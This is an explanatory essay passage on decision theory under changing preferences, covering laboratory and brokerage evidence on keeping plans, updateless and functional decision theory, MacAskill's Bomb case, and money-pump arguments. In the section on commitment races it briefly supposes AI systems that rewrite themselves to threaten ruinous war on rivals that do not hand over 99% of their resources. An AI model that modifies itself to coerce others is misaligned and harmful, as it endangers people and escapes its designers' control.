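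Before running the experiment, Caferra and colleagues tested their method on simulated people whose types they knew. It misclassified 38% of simulated expected-utility maximisers as resolute. In the experiment, it labelled 21 of the 58 paid students resolute, close to the 22 or so expected if all of them were expected-utility maximisers. The comparison is rough because the simulations used particular values for people's caution and accuracy, but the experiment gives little reason to think that any of the students were overcoming a later preference.

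Hey and Panaccione's evidence is stronger. They found 18 people whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility and whose choices fitted the resolute type significantly better than any other. In their simulations, the method mislabelled 12% of myopic people as resolute, but none of the naive people. This is fair evidence that some people carry out plans they would not choose afresh, even when nothing binds them to those plans.

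The experiment is weaker evidence about willpower. People made the later choice within a minute or so of the earlier one, only a few euros were at stake, and nobody had a craving to resist. The allocations also don't show whether a person overrode a new preference or, like Machina's agent, had none to override, since both would put €23.32 on Left in the example above.

In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2021) also studied choices with unknown probabilities, and asked whether people who violated the standard principles did so as part of a conscious strategy. Among participants who were not neutral towards unknown odds, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. The most common type among people with non-standard preferences has been naive in one experiment, resolute in another and sophisticated in a third. The share of each type seems to depend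 heavily on the task and the statistical model, and none of these figures is a reliable estimate for people in general.

### The driver in the laboratory

The absent-minded driver allows a more direct comparison of plans with later choices, because experimenters can pay people for both. Levati, Uhl and Zultan did this with 144 students in Jena, Germany (*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, 2013). At the planning stage, each student looked at a road map with three payoffs and filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". At each of the two exits, the computer drew a ball and put it back, so the probability of continuing was the same at both.

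At the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and the student filled a new urn each time, first for the first exit and then for the second. Every set of payoffs came in four colours, which made it hard to remember whether a map had already appeared. Unlike the original driver, the students saw each map a second time even if they had left at the first exit, though the second decision then made no difference.

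Students mostly forgot whether they had seen a map before. They continued slightly more often on a map's first appearance, but much of this difference arose because they continued less as the session went on. This was sensible, since early maps were more likely to be new. To rule out both memory and this use of timing, Levati and colleagues ran versions in which the computer randomly decided which of the two urns applied to which exit. They ran each procedure with and without asking students to guess where they were, for a total of four versions with 36 students each.

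One of the ten main sets of payoffs was 0 for the first exit, 40 for the second and 10 for passing both, the same as the original driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. The best plan is to continue 67% of the time. The students chose these average probabilities:

| Version | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real order, no guess | 77% | 53% |
| Real order, with guess | 78% | 44% |
| Random order, no guess | 80% | 76% |
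| Random order, with guess | 74% | 69% |

The average probability of continuing was lower at the action stage for all ten sets of payoffs in all four versions. Of the 40 differences, 35 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other five came from the random-order versions. Across the ten sets, students at the action stage continued about 69% as often as they had planned in the real-order versions, and about 85% as often in the random-order versions. Memory and timing may explain some of the gap in the real-order versions, but they cannot explain the smaller gap in the random-order versions.

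The direction of the change matches Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, in which a driver who may already be at the second exit has a reason to leave more often. It does not match the theory of Aumann, Hart and Perry, in which the best plan is still best once the driver is on the road. Their theory is about what a driver should do, so the mismatch does not count against it, since the students may have reasoned badly.

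There are signs that they did. In the random-order version with guesses, students' guesses about the current exit were no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet with the payoffs above, they continued 75% of the time when they guessed that they were at the first exit and 59% of the time when they guessed the second. Another map paid 50 for the first exit, 10 for the second and 30 for passing both, so the best policy was always to leave. Students planned to continue only 2% of the time on this map, but they continued 23% of the time at the action stage, which makes sense only for someone who knows they have reached the second exit. Levati and colleagues suggest that people are swayed by what they would do if they knew where they were. Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis does not include that habit, so the experiment supports their prediction more than their account of the reasoning behind it.

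Levati and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller that is relevant to Gilboa's proposal to replace the driver with two agents. Huck and Müller assigned a different person to each exit. Over repeated rounds, pairs learned to have one person continue and the other leave, which is the solution Piccione and Rubinstein had objected to.

### Traders who write down their plans

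Outside the laboratory, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) compared traders' plans with their later behaviour at an online brokerage with about 190,000 traders in more than 150 countries. Whenever they open a position, traders there must set a loss and a gain at which they will sell. Most set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, so they planned to get out early if the price fell and hold on if it rose. In practice they did the opposite. After losses they changed the limit to allow a larger loss, and after gains they sold before reaching the limit they had set.

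Price movements can contain news about an asset, so some of these traders may have had good reason to revise their plans. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 2,621 participants, who could accept a fair gamble repeatedly and stop whenever they liked. A win or loss in one round gave no information about the next. When participants had to set binding limits, more than 80% chose to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and the average limit for gains was over three times the limit for losses. Participants who decided round by round were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

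Someone betting 10 at a time on a fair coin might plan to stop when they are 10 down or 30 up. If they can play long enough, this plan gives them a 75% chance of losing 10 and a 25% chance of winning 30. People who give too much weight to small chances of a large prize may like the plan even if they would refuse a single toss. But once they are losing, each further loss hurts less, and they would rather keep betting than accept the loss. If they end up stopping when they are 10 up or 30 down instead, they have a 75% chance of winning 10 and a 25% chance of losing 30.

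Heimer and colleagues found that neither expected utility theory nor uneven weighting of probabilities could explain the pattern without also assuming that people judge gains and losses from a starting point. They also asked another group to choose among the planned prospect, the actual prospect, and a guaranteed payment, with each prospect presented as a single gamble. Participants overwhelmingly chose the planned prospect. This suggests that people liked the plan for the range of outcomes it offered, not just because it allowed them to keep playing.

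### What accepting a commitment reveals

More participants agreed to start gambling when they set binding limits than when they faced the sequence of gambles without setting limits. Heimer and colleagues take this to suggest that some people foresee departing from their plans. Participants in another version, who set limits they could later ignore, were just as likely to start gambling as those with binding limits, but most of them then departed from their limits. Heimer and colleagues conclude that people may trust non-binding commitments too much.

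That result also weakens the evidence for foresight. People who knew they would depart from their plans should have valued binding limits more than limits they could ignore, but on average participants did not. Another explanation is that being asked to set limits showed participants how to turn a dull gamble into one with a small chance of a large prize. People who faced the sequence without being asked to set limits may not have noticed this possibility. Le Yaouanq notes that some people may also accept a commitment only to save themselves effort later.

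Limits that people can change may do harm. Heimer and colleagues point to European rules that encourage investors to plan when they would sell at a loss but do not require them to follow that plan. An investor who trusts such a limit may take a risk they would otherwise have refused, then keep the investment as the losses grow.

It is harder to establish whether departing from the plan is a mistake. Heimer and colleagues acknowledge that both the plan and the later choices seem to depend on questionable ways of weighing odds and losses, so neither is an obvious standard for judging the other. They ran a further study that presented the decisions differently while keeping their structure the same, and they interpret the results as support for judging people by their plans. By that standard, departing from the plan makes people worse off. But someone who thinks only a person's present preferences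 matter could accept all these findings and still say that a trader who now prefers to hold on should do so. Hey and Panaccione likewise leave open whether the earlier preferences of their resolute majority are the true ones.

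## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy from the prior

A resolute chooser needs an earlier decision to keep to. In counterfactual mugging there isn't one, because the person first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays Omega anyway. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the beliefs it had before observing anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed.

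### A theory written for programs

Wei Dai proposed the idea on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Many contributors there wanted to know how a safe artificial intelligence should make decisions. An AI that can rewrite its own code has a reason to do so if it expects to reverse its decisions. The CDT agent that installed a new procedure on a Monday had this reason. Such rewriting is described on LessWrong as inherently risky, but an agent that already acts as it would have bound itself to act has no such reason to do it.

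Dai asks readers to imagine being the AI's decision algorithm. They have their own source code S and an input string containing all their memories and observations, and they must return an output. To choose one, they consider what would follow if S returned each possible output on that input. Any program that runs S on the same input, or runs different code that always gives the same answers as S, will get the same output. Dai treats the whole physical world as a program in which S may run in several places, such as inside the agent and inside a simulation that a predictor ran last week. The agent picks the output that leads to the best overall outcome.

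*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) argues that the central lesson can be separated from the discussion of AI. That is right for most of the cases in this literature, since a decision tree with probabilities contains everything the agent needs.

In Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If its code returns "pay" on the input "tails", it ends with $0 after tails and, assuming Omega predicts correctly, $10,100 after heads, for an average of $5,050. If its code returns "refuse", it keeps its $100 either way. The agent has seen tails, but it still gives heads a weight of one half, so it pays.

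An agent that never updates might seem unable to learn anything, and Dai's second example shows why that is wrong. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. It scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happens, and wants the highest average score. Let x be the probability its policy states after a first red ball. The part of the prior expected score that depends on x is

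1/2 × [ 4/9 × log x + 5/9 × log(1 − x) ],

because half of all runs begin with red, and in those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red. The best x is 4/9, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. The factor of 1/2 would matter only if the agent could trade a loss in these runs for a gain in the others, and here it can't.

The two methods agree whenever the payoff in each branch depends only on what the policy prescribes in that branch, which is the assumption behind Jaffray's algebra. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails. An agent that updates on tails ignores that payoff, and an updateless agent counts it.

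### Two versions of the rule

Write o for the observation, a for an act and U for utility. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that maximises

E[ U | the agent does a, and o is true ].

Dai's original rule, now called UDT 1.0, picks the act that maximises

E[ U | the agent's code returns a on input o ].

The observation still tells the agent which input it is responding to, but no longer changes the weight of each branch. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expectation out as a sum:

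Σ M(o, a, E) × U(E).

Here E is one possible complete history of everything the agent cares about, and M is the probability the agent assigns to that history if its code were to return a on input o.

Dai soon found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take $20 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

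Suppose the agent sees heads, and its prior gives probability t to choosing $10 on tails. If it treats the two choices as unrelated, choosing $10 on heads is worth 10t and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − t), so it chooses $10 if t is above two thirds. By the same reasoning, it chooses $10 on tails if its prior gives a probability above two thirds to choosing $10 on heads. If both probabilities are that high, the agent chooses $10 in both cases, as it expected, and gets $10 when it could have had $20.

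UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing a whole policy π, which assigns an act to every possible observation. The agent finds the policy π* that maximises

E[ U | the agent's policy is π ],

and then does π*(o). With the coin, there are four policies. Choosing $10 on both sides is worth 10, choosing $20 on both is worth 20, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent no longer needs an opinion about what it would do on the other side, because the policy settles both choices at once.

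The repair matters even more when two copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2, each must press button A or button B, and they win only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own act has no reason to prefer either button. Under UDT 1.1, both copies compare the same list of policies. If they break ties the same way, they choose the same policy, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and each presses the button that the policy assigns to its number.

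McAllister points out that the search for π* does not use the observation, so an agent could do it once and then look up the answers. This is feasible only in small problems. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals before choosing between two acts has 1,024 possible observations and about 10^308 policies.

### The rule in the earlier cases

The repair makes no difference in the original Newcomb's problem, because there is only one thing the agent can see. A policy is then just an act, and taking one box is worth 990,000 against 11,000. When both boxes are transparent, the agent may see that the second box is full or that it is empty, so it has four policies:

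| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the first policy and leaves $1,000 behind when it sees the million. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing between policies is not enough to produce this result, because the agent must also leave the observation out of its probabilities. An agent that compared policies after updating on the sight of the million would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

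The absent-minded driver can't tell the two exits apart, so a policy is a single probability of continuing, and updateless decision theory selects the plan made in the bar. The theory also has Alice carry out her threat after a theft if she assigned theft a low enough prior probability.

### Functional decision theory and Meacham's rule

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function computed by its decision procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call two systems subjunctively dependent if they compute the same function. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator agree because they are both adding, though neither causes the other's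 answer.

FDT and UDT differ mainly in how they connect the agent's output to the rest of the world. In FDT, as in causal decision theory (CDT), the agent evaluates its options by intervening on a graph. It intervenes on the function's output, which influences everything that depends on it. Dai's version of UDT is closer to EDT, because the agent conditions on its output as it would on news. In FDT as first published, the agent also chooses only the output for its present observation, as in UDT 1.0. MacDermott and colleagues think the two theories are meant to use the same notion of dependence, but note that neither has a formal definition that would settle the matter.

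They also separate the two ingredients of FDT by asking what CDT and EDT agents would do if they also chose policies without updating. In the last column of the table, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
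| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box because the predictor responds to the agent's policy, so a different policy would cause a different prediction. It still defects against the twin because the agent does not cause the twin's policy. The reversals in the first two columns therefore disappear without any new view of causation. Only cooperating with the twin requires the agent to treat a copy's choice as in some sense its own.

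The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule from the literature on self-binding. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), he proposed that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it had the chance to do so. His cohesive decision theory appears to agree with UDT except where the two differ about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise.

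Meacham also had to deal with policies that nobody could predict accurately. Suppose the predictor fills the second transparent box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing makes every prediction false. MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham forbids such policies. They prefer a predictor who asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because every policy answers that question.

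### An agent that chooses policies

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that chooses between policies and tried it on Newcomb's problem. In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is ten times that probability, plus the extra dollar whenever the agent takes both boxes:

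11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The last term is positive when α is above 0.55, so the best policy is to always take one box above that threshold and always take both below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and an EDT agent would also take one box here. The experiment shows that an agent can run this kind of procedure, but it does not test whether the procedure beats its rivals in harder cases.

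When an observation rules out some branches, the agent stops assigning probability to them but keeps a running total of what they were worth. In counterfactual mugging, after seeing tails, the agent would still count half of the $10,000 from heads in favor of a policy of paying. Subtracting half of the $100 payment from this $5,000 gives $4,950, the same figure as before the toss. The agent can therefore update without reversing its decisions, provided that it keeps track of how its policy affects the branches it has ruled out.

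### Resolute choice without a resolution

McClennen's resolute chooser and an updateless agent both give up separability, since both let closed branches affect what they do now. The resolute chooser follows a plan it made earlier, whereas an updateless agent can work out the best policy for the first time when it is already facing Omega. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in the transparent boxes problem, an agent that does what it would have precommitted to do gets the same results as one that did precommit.

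This makes UDT more demanding than Gauthier's test, because the branches in which a policy succeeds still count after it has failed. UDT also avoids the objection that a past decision has no authority over the present, since it involves no past decision. A critic can instead ask why beliefs the agent no longer holds should have authority.

UDT does not prevent every kind of reversal. It fixes the agent's probabilities at their prior values but takes its utilities as given. The impatient agent who can have 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 12 reverses because its utilities change while its probabilities stay the same. On day 10 it values the later reward at only 50, so if it chooses a policy then, using its prior probabilities and current utilities, it takes the 100. UDT prevents this reversal only if the agent evaluates policies using its day 0 utilities along with its prior probabilities.

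The theory could require an agent to keep its original utility function, and an AI designer who gives an AI a single fixed utility function has in effect done this. The requirement is harder to defend as advice for people. It would have the impatient agent wait, but it would also have Mark, the boy who dislikes girls, avoid them for life because that was his original preference. An agent that plans from its early beliefs can still respond to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. It has no similar way to improve its original utility function unless that function already favors the change.

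### A box with a bomb in it

The philosopher William MacAskill raised the best-known objection to these theories in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines someone who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take it. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person's choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that they would take Right, and kept Left empty if she predicted that they would take Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put in the bomb. The person is the last one in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from or respond to what they do.

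An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. An updateless agent usually does too, because it chooses the policy that looks best from the prior. A policy of taking Right on seeing the bomb costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left almost always costs nothing but kills the agent with probability 10^−24. If death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars, Left is the better policy when D is less than 10^26. Someone who would not accept even that small a chance of death to save $100 would take Right.

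MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows which state of the world it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, but the person in front of the boxes has none, because they know that Left means death and Right means losing $100.

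In a reply to MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, a researcher who works on UDT, argues that the case as described leaves out half of the problem, because a decision problem should always include a definite account of how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, the predictor is almost never wrong, so agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. Demski judges a theory by how its followers do across every situation the account makes possible, and by that measure taking Left is best.

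*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) tries to make the verdict less strange by replacing the bomb with a ransom demand. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and ask for $100 to release it. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs him money, so he first predicts whether the company will pay. He almost never attacks a company known to refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times he predicts wrongly, and the company loses its data. Most people can see the point of refusing, even though in that one case the company would be better off paying.

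The comparison shows that Bomb has a familiar structure, but refusing a ransom may be appealing partly because of features that Bomb excludes. A company that refuses a ransom punishes the criminal and discourages others, while the agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe and can do neither. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a blackmail case that also lacks these features. The victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once, and will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Being someone who refuses would have made blackmail less likely, but the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

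Other replies to MacAskill concern what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, its choice is no evidence of what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. An updateless agent who sees one then takes Right, and the objection no longer applies. If the simulation saw a bomb, a person who sees a bomb cannot rule out being the simulation. Someone who cares only about what happens to themselves might reason that taking Left makes no difference to them if they are simulated and kills them if they are real, so they should take Right.

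UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". It makes an agent care about its copies. A designer can choose such utilities for an AI, but they are a restriction when the theory is applied to people. Even so, the selfish person would want to bind themselves to take Left before opening their eyes.

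### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT by pointing out that its followers get more utility. MacAskill and Schwarz both question what this means. Whether an agent sees a million dollars in the transparent box or sees that it is empty, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how likely each kind of agent is to see the million. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since it would be better not to be an FDT agent in a world where people burned them at the stake.

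Demski answers that UDT clearly defines success as the highest expected utility on the agent's own prior. By that standard, no policy can beat the one UDT 1.1 selects, at least when there is a single agent and the problem is fully specified. But this is true by definition, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that the prior is the right standard.

Schwarz gives a case in which the wider standard seems especially odd. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, which leaves him with a worse life than a CDT agent in his position. A defender can reply that families who decide against children tend to leave no descendants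 to compare with him. This reply won't persuade anyone who rejected the same reply in Bomb.

Schwarz also suggests that different motives can bring some of the same benefits. A CDT agent who cares as much about their twin's prison sentence as their own will stay silent, and one with a strong sense of pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Evolution may have given people such feelings for this reason. These agents still want to follow their plans when the time comes, so they have no reversal to overcome. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doesn't mind because predictors like the one in that problem hardly ever appear in worlds like ours.

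### A theory of commitment

Some sympathisers give up the claim that taking Left is rational and read these theories as accounts of which commitments to make. Almost everyone agrees that, before meeting a reliable blackmailer, it would be good to bind oneself not to pay. On this reading, a person should resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who succeeds in resolving this acts much like an updateless agent. They can accept that taking Left is the worse act and take Left anyway, as someone might keep a promise that has turned out badly.

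MacAskill prefers a similar alternative, which uses CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Gauthier and Parfit disagreed over whether a good disposition makes the act it produces rational, and MacAskill sides with Parfit. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can decide between them.

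Reading UDT as a theory of commitment makes it easier to accept but narrows what it covers. A CDT agent that commits itself today, like the agent that rewrote itself on a Monday, has a causal reason to cover a prediction only if it can still influence that prediction. Under UDT, the agent pays Omega regardless of when the scan took place. This difference may matter little to people, since nobody has been scanning them, but it would matter to an AI whose developers had kept earlier copies of it. Someone who wants the wider commitment needs a reason that doesn't depend on the commitment's effects, and the original dispute was about whether such reasons exist.

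### Learning, and which prior to use

MacAskill raises a simpler worry about relying on the prior. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus sandwiches, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. Maximising expected utility on his prior seems to require him to order avocado.

It does not, because a policy can depend on what he tastes. Suppose his prior put a 70% chance on avocado being his favourite, and that he gets 10 from his favourite and 6 from the other. Always ordering avocado is worth 8.8 on that prior, while ordering whichever he turns out to prefer is worth 10. Demski gives this reply, and it works for the same reason the agent with the urn learns from each draw.

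The prior does cause trouble when branches affect one another. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability w to a world in which a being like Omega pays it $10,000 if it would give away $100 in the actual world. The agent then learns for certain that it is not in that other world. Under UDT, it still gives away the $100 if 10,000w is more than 100(1 − w), which is true whenever w is above about 1%. An agent that updates would ignore the other world after ruling it out, but an updateless agent keeps giving it the same weight, so a mistaken prior can keep costing it money however much it learns.

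The agent's choice therefore depends on when its prior is fixed. If the prior dates from just before Omega's toss, the agent pays $100 because of a coin that everyone agrees was fair. If it dates from before the agent knew anything, the agent must weigh every kind of being that might have rewarded or punished it, with no evidence about which of them exist. A prior from after the toss gives the same answer as ordinary updating. Dai's definition does not specify a date. An AI's designer can use the moment when the AI starts running, but a person has no obvious equivalent, since nobody has a full set of beliefs at birth.

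Bad priors can lead to large losses even for agents that do update. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, agents repeatedly chose between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually gave the higher reward occasionally brought a loss of 1,000. When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior matched that figure had a catastrophe rate of 4%, while one whose prior gave risky worlds a 1% chance had a rate of 65%.

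Aryal and colleagues' own agent needs no prior probability for this question because it chooses the policy with the best worst case. It matched the well-informed Bayesian agent in the risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, where caution was unnecessary, it typically fell about 40 points short of the best possible result, while the Bayesian agent fell less than 1 point short.

### Mathematics the agent has not done

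An updateless agent has to know what would happen under each policy it might follow. It will follow only one, and which one it follows is a mathematical fact about its code. The agent must therefore be uncertain about that fact and reason sensibly about what would be true if it were different. In a 2009 post, Dai assigned this reasoning to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left how it works as an open problem. According to LessWrong's account, this kind of uncertainty still lacks a proper formal theory.

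Schwarz thinks the difficulty may be fatal to FDT, where the agent supposes outright that a function has an output it does not have. Mathematicians also reason from false suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, but they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and stop there. If FDT agents reasoned this way, every consequence would follow from every act they don't choose. They would conclude that if they took both boxes, the second would be empty, and also that it would contain a million.

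It can also be unclear whether a predictor computes the same function as the agent. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. In his view, whether the two run the same algorithm depends only on what the sign means in that country. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies that the agent needs only a mapping it can check and use between its own inputs and outputs and the predictor's. For the calculators, relabeling the signs provides that mapping. If the agent finds no such mapping, as with a predictor who bases predictions only on nationality, it falls back on CDT and takes both boxes.

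This reply gives workable advice in simple cases, but mathematical knowledge raises a further problem. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the millionth decimal digit of pi, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent would have considered odd and even equally likely and wanted to commit to paying. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that the digit could never have been even. To pay anyway, it must still use a prior that gives a mathematical falsehood a 50% chance. Yet the agent cannot ignore all of its mathematical knowledge, because it needs some to work out which policy is best, and UDT does not specify how much it should ignore.

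### Races to commit

Further problems arise when several agents choose policies in response to one another. Suppose two agents divide 10 units by each making a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. If one agent irrevocably commits to demanding 9 and the other responds to that commitment, the first gets 9, because the other will accept 1 rather than get nothing. If both commit to demanding 9, neither gets anything.

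Let s be the probability that the opponent responds, and suppose that other opponents have committed to demanding 9. Committing to demand 9 is worth 9s. A fairer policy is to demand 5 from opponents who respond and accept 1 from those who have committed, which is worth 5s + (1 − s). Committing is better when s is above one fifth. An agent that learns its opponent has already committed would do best to accept 1, so it has a reason to commit before it finds out. It may even have a reason to commit before thinking carefully, in case careful thought reveals what the opponent will do. Contributors to LessWrong have imagined AI systems that rewrite themselves to start a ruinous war with any rival that does not hand over 99% of its resources, though the rivals could do the same.

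An updateless agent still faces this race. An agent that ignores its opponent's commitment is harder to exploit, and an opponent who can predict this may not bother to commit. But two agents that each ignore the other's commitment can both demand 9. Which policy is best on the prior depends on the probabilities the prior assigns to the opponent's possible policies, and the opponent's policy depends in turn on what it expects the agent to do. Demski accepts that UDT's standard of success does not yet extend to problems with several agents.

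Commenters on Dai's original post had already raised a related difficulty. Two people each design an AI, and the two AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. Each designer would defect in the AI's place, and so wants an AI that defects, but two AIs that regarded their choices as linked would cooperate. One reader suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted. Another called this "pass the buck" decision theory, because the creator then has to decide how to play against the other creator.

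## Whether reversing a plan is irrational

Resolute choosers and updateless agents both take actions that look worse to them when the time comes. This makes sense only if there is something wrong with reversing a plan. The usual objection to reversing is that it can leave an agent worse off no matter what happens.

### Paying to end where one started

Suppose that on day 0 the impatient agent from the discounting example owns a claim to 100 on day 10. A trader offers to exchange this for a claim to 150 on day 12, for a fee of 1. The agent values the two claims at about 9.1 and 11.5, so it pays. On day 9 it values the same claims at 50 and 37.5, so when the trader offers to swap them back for a fee of 10, it pays again. It now owns its original claim and is 11 poorer.

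The trader profited without luck or any information the agent lacked. But a sophisticated chooser with the same preferences would look ahead on day 0, predict that it will trade back, see that the first fee would buy nothing, and refuse the first trade. The trader's profit therefore depends on the agent's naivety as well as its change of preference.

Some agents lose money in this way without ever reversing a preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C, and ends up with C again and $97. Philosophers call such a person a money pump. The encyclopedia also cites versions of the argument in which the victim correctly anticipates every offer and still pays. Alex loses money because his preferences were circular from the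 start, so a sure loss does not by itself show that someone has dropped a plan.

### A strategy that does worse whatever happens

An agent with foresight can lose out even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows people to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

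u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and p₂ the probability of getting at least u₂. If r(p) = p, the sum is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda, an imaginary follower of the theory, has r(p) = p², so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only 25 to her.

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that preferences like Rhoda's can lead a person to adopt a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative in every possible state of the world. (The sure-thing principle tells people to ignore any outcome that two options share when choosing between them.) The payoffs in a set of lecture slides by Briggs, *Risk*, show how this can happen. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the figures are utilities:

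| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gamble | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Gamble with bonus | 1 | 2,001 | 1,001 |

Suppose Rhoda can take the gamble with the bonus immediately, or wait. If she waits and the ticket is above 11, she gets 1,000. If it is 11 or below, she is told so and then chooses between the safe 1,000 and the gamble. Before the draw, she values the safe plan at 1,000, the gamble at 990.1 and the gamble with the bonus at 991.1, so she waits, planning to choose the safe 1,000. But once she hears that the ticket is 11 or below, the gamble has ten chances in eleven of paying 2,000. She now values it at about 1,653 and takes it. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with 1 less than if she had taken the gamble with the bonus immediately.

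A sophisticated Rhoda would foresee this and take the bonus. But if the immediate offer is changed to 999 for certain, she accepts it because she knows that waiting would lead to the gamble, worth 990.1. She too then ends up with less than she could have had, since waiting and then playing safe would have given her 1,000 on every ticket. Eulalie, who maximises expected utility, prefers the gamble to the safe 1,000 both before and after the news, so she has no plan to abandon.

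Buchak had argued that Rhoda could behave rationally over time by being either sophisticated or resolute. Briggs denies that sophistication is enough. In her reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that either is enough, but grants that the criticism brings out real costs of her theory. The example is easy to handle if Rhoda is resolute, since she waits, plays safe and gets 1,000. If she is sophisticated, much depends on whether waiting and playing safe counts as an available option. She can say that it was never available, because she would have gambled. Her critic can answer that only her own preferences would have stopped her from playing safe.

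Briggs also argues that people like Rhoda find ordinary decisions harder, because they cannot calculate the value of a branch of a decision tree once and then reuse it. Buchak replies that Rhoda can still simplify her problems in natural ways.

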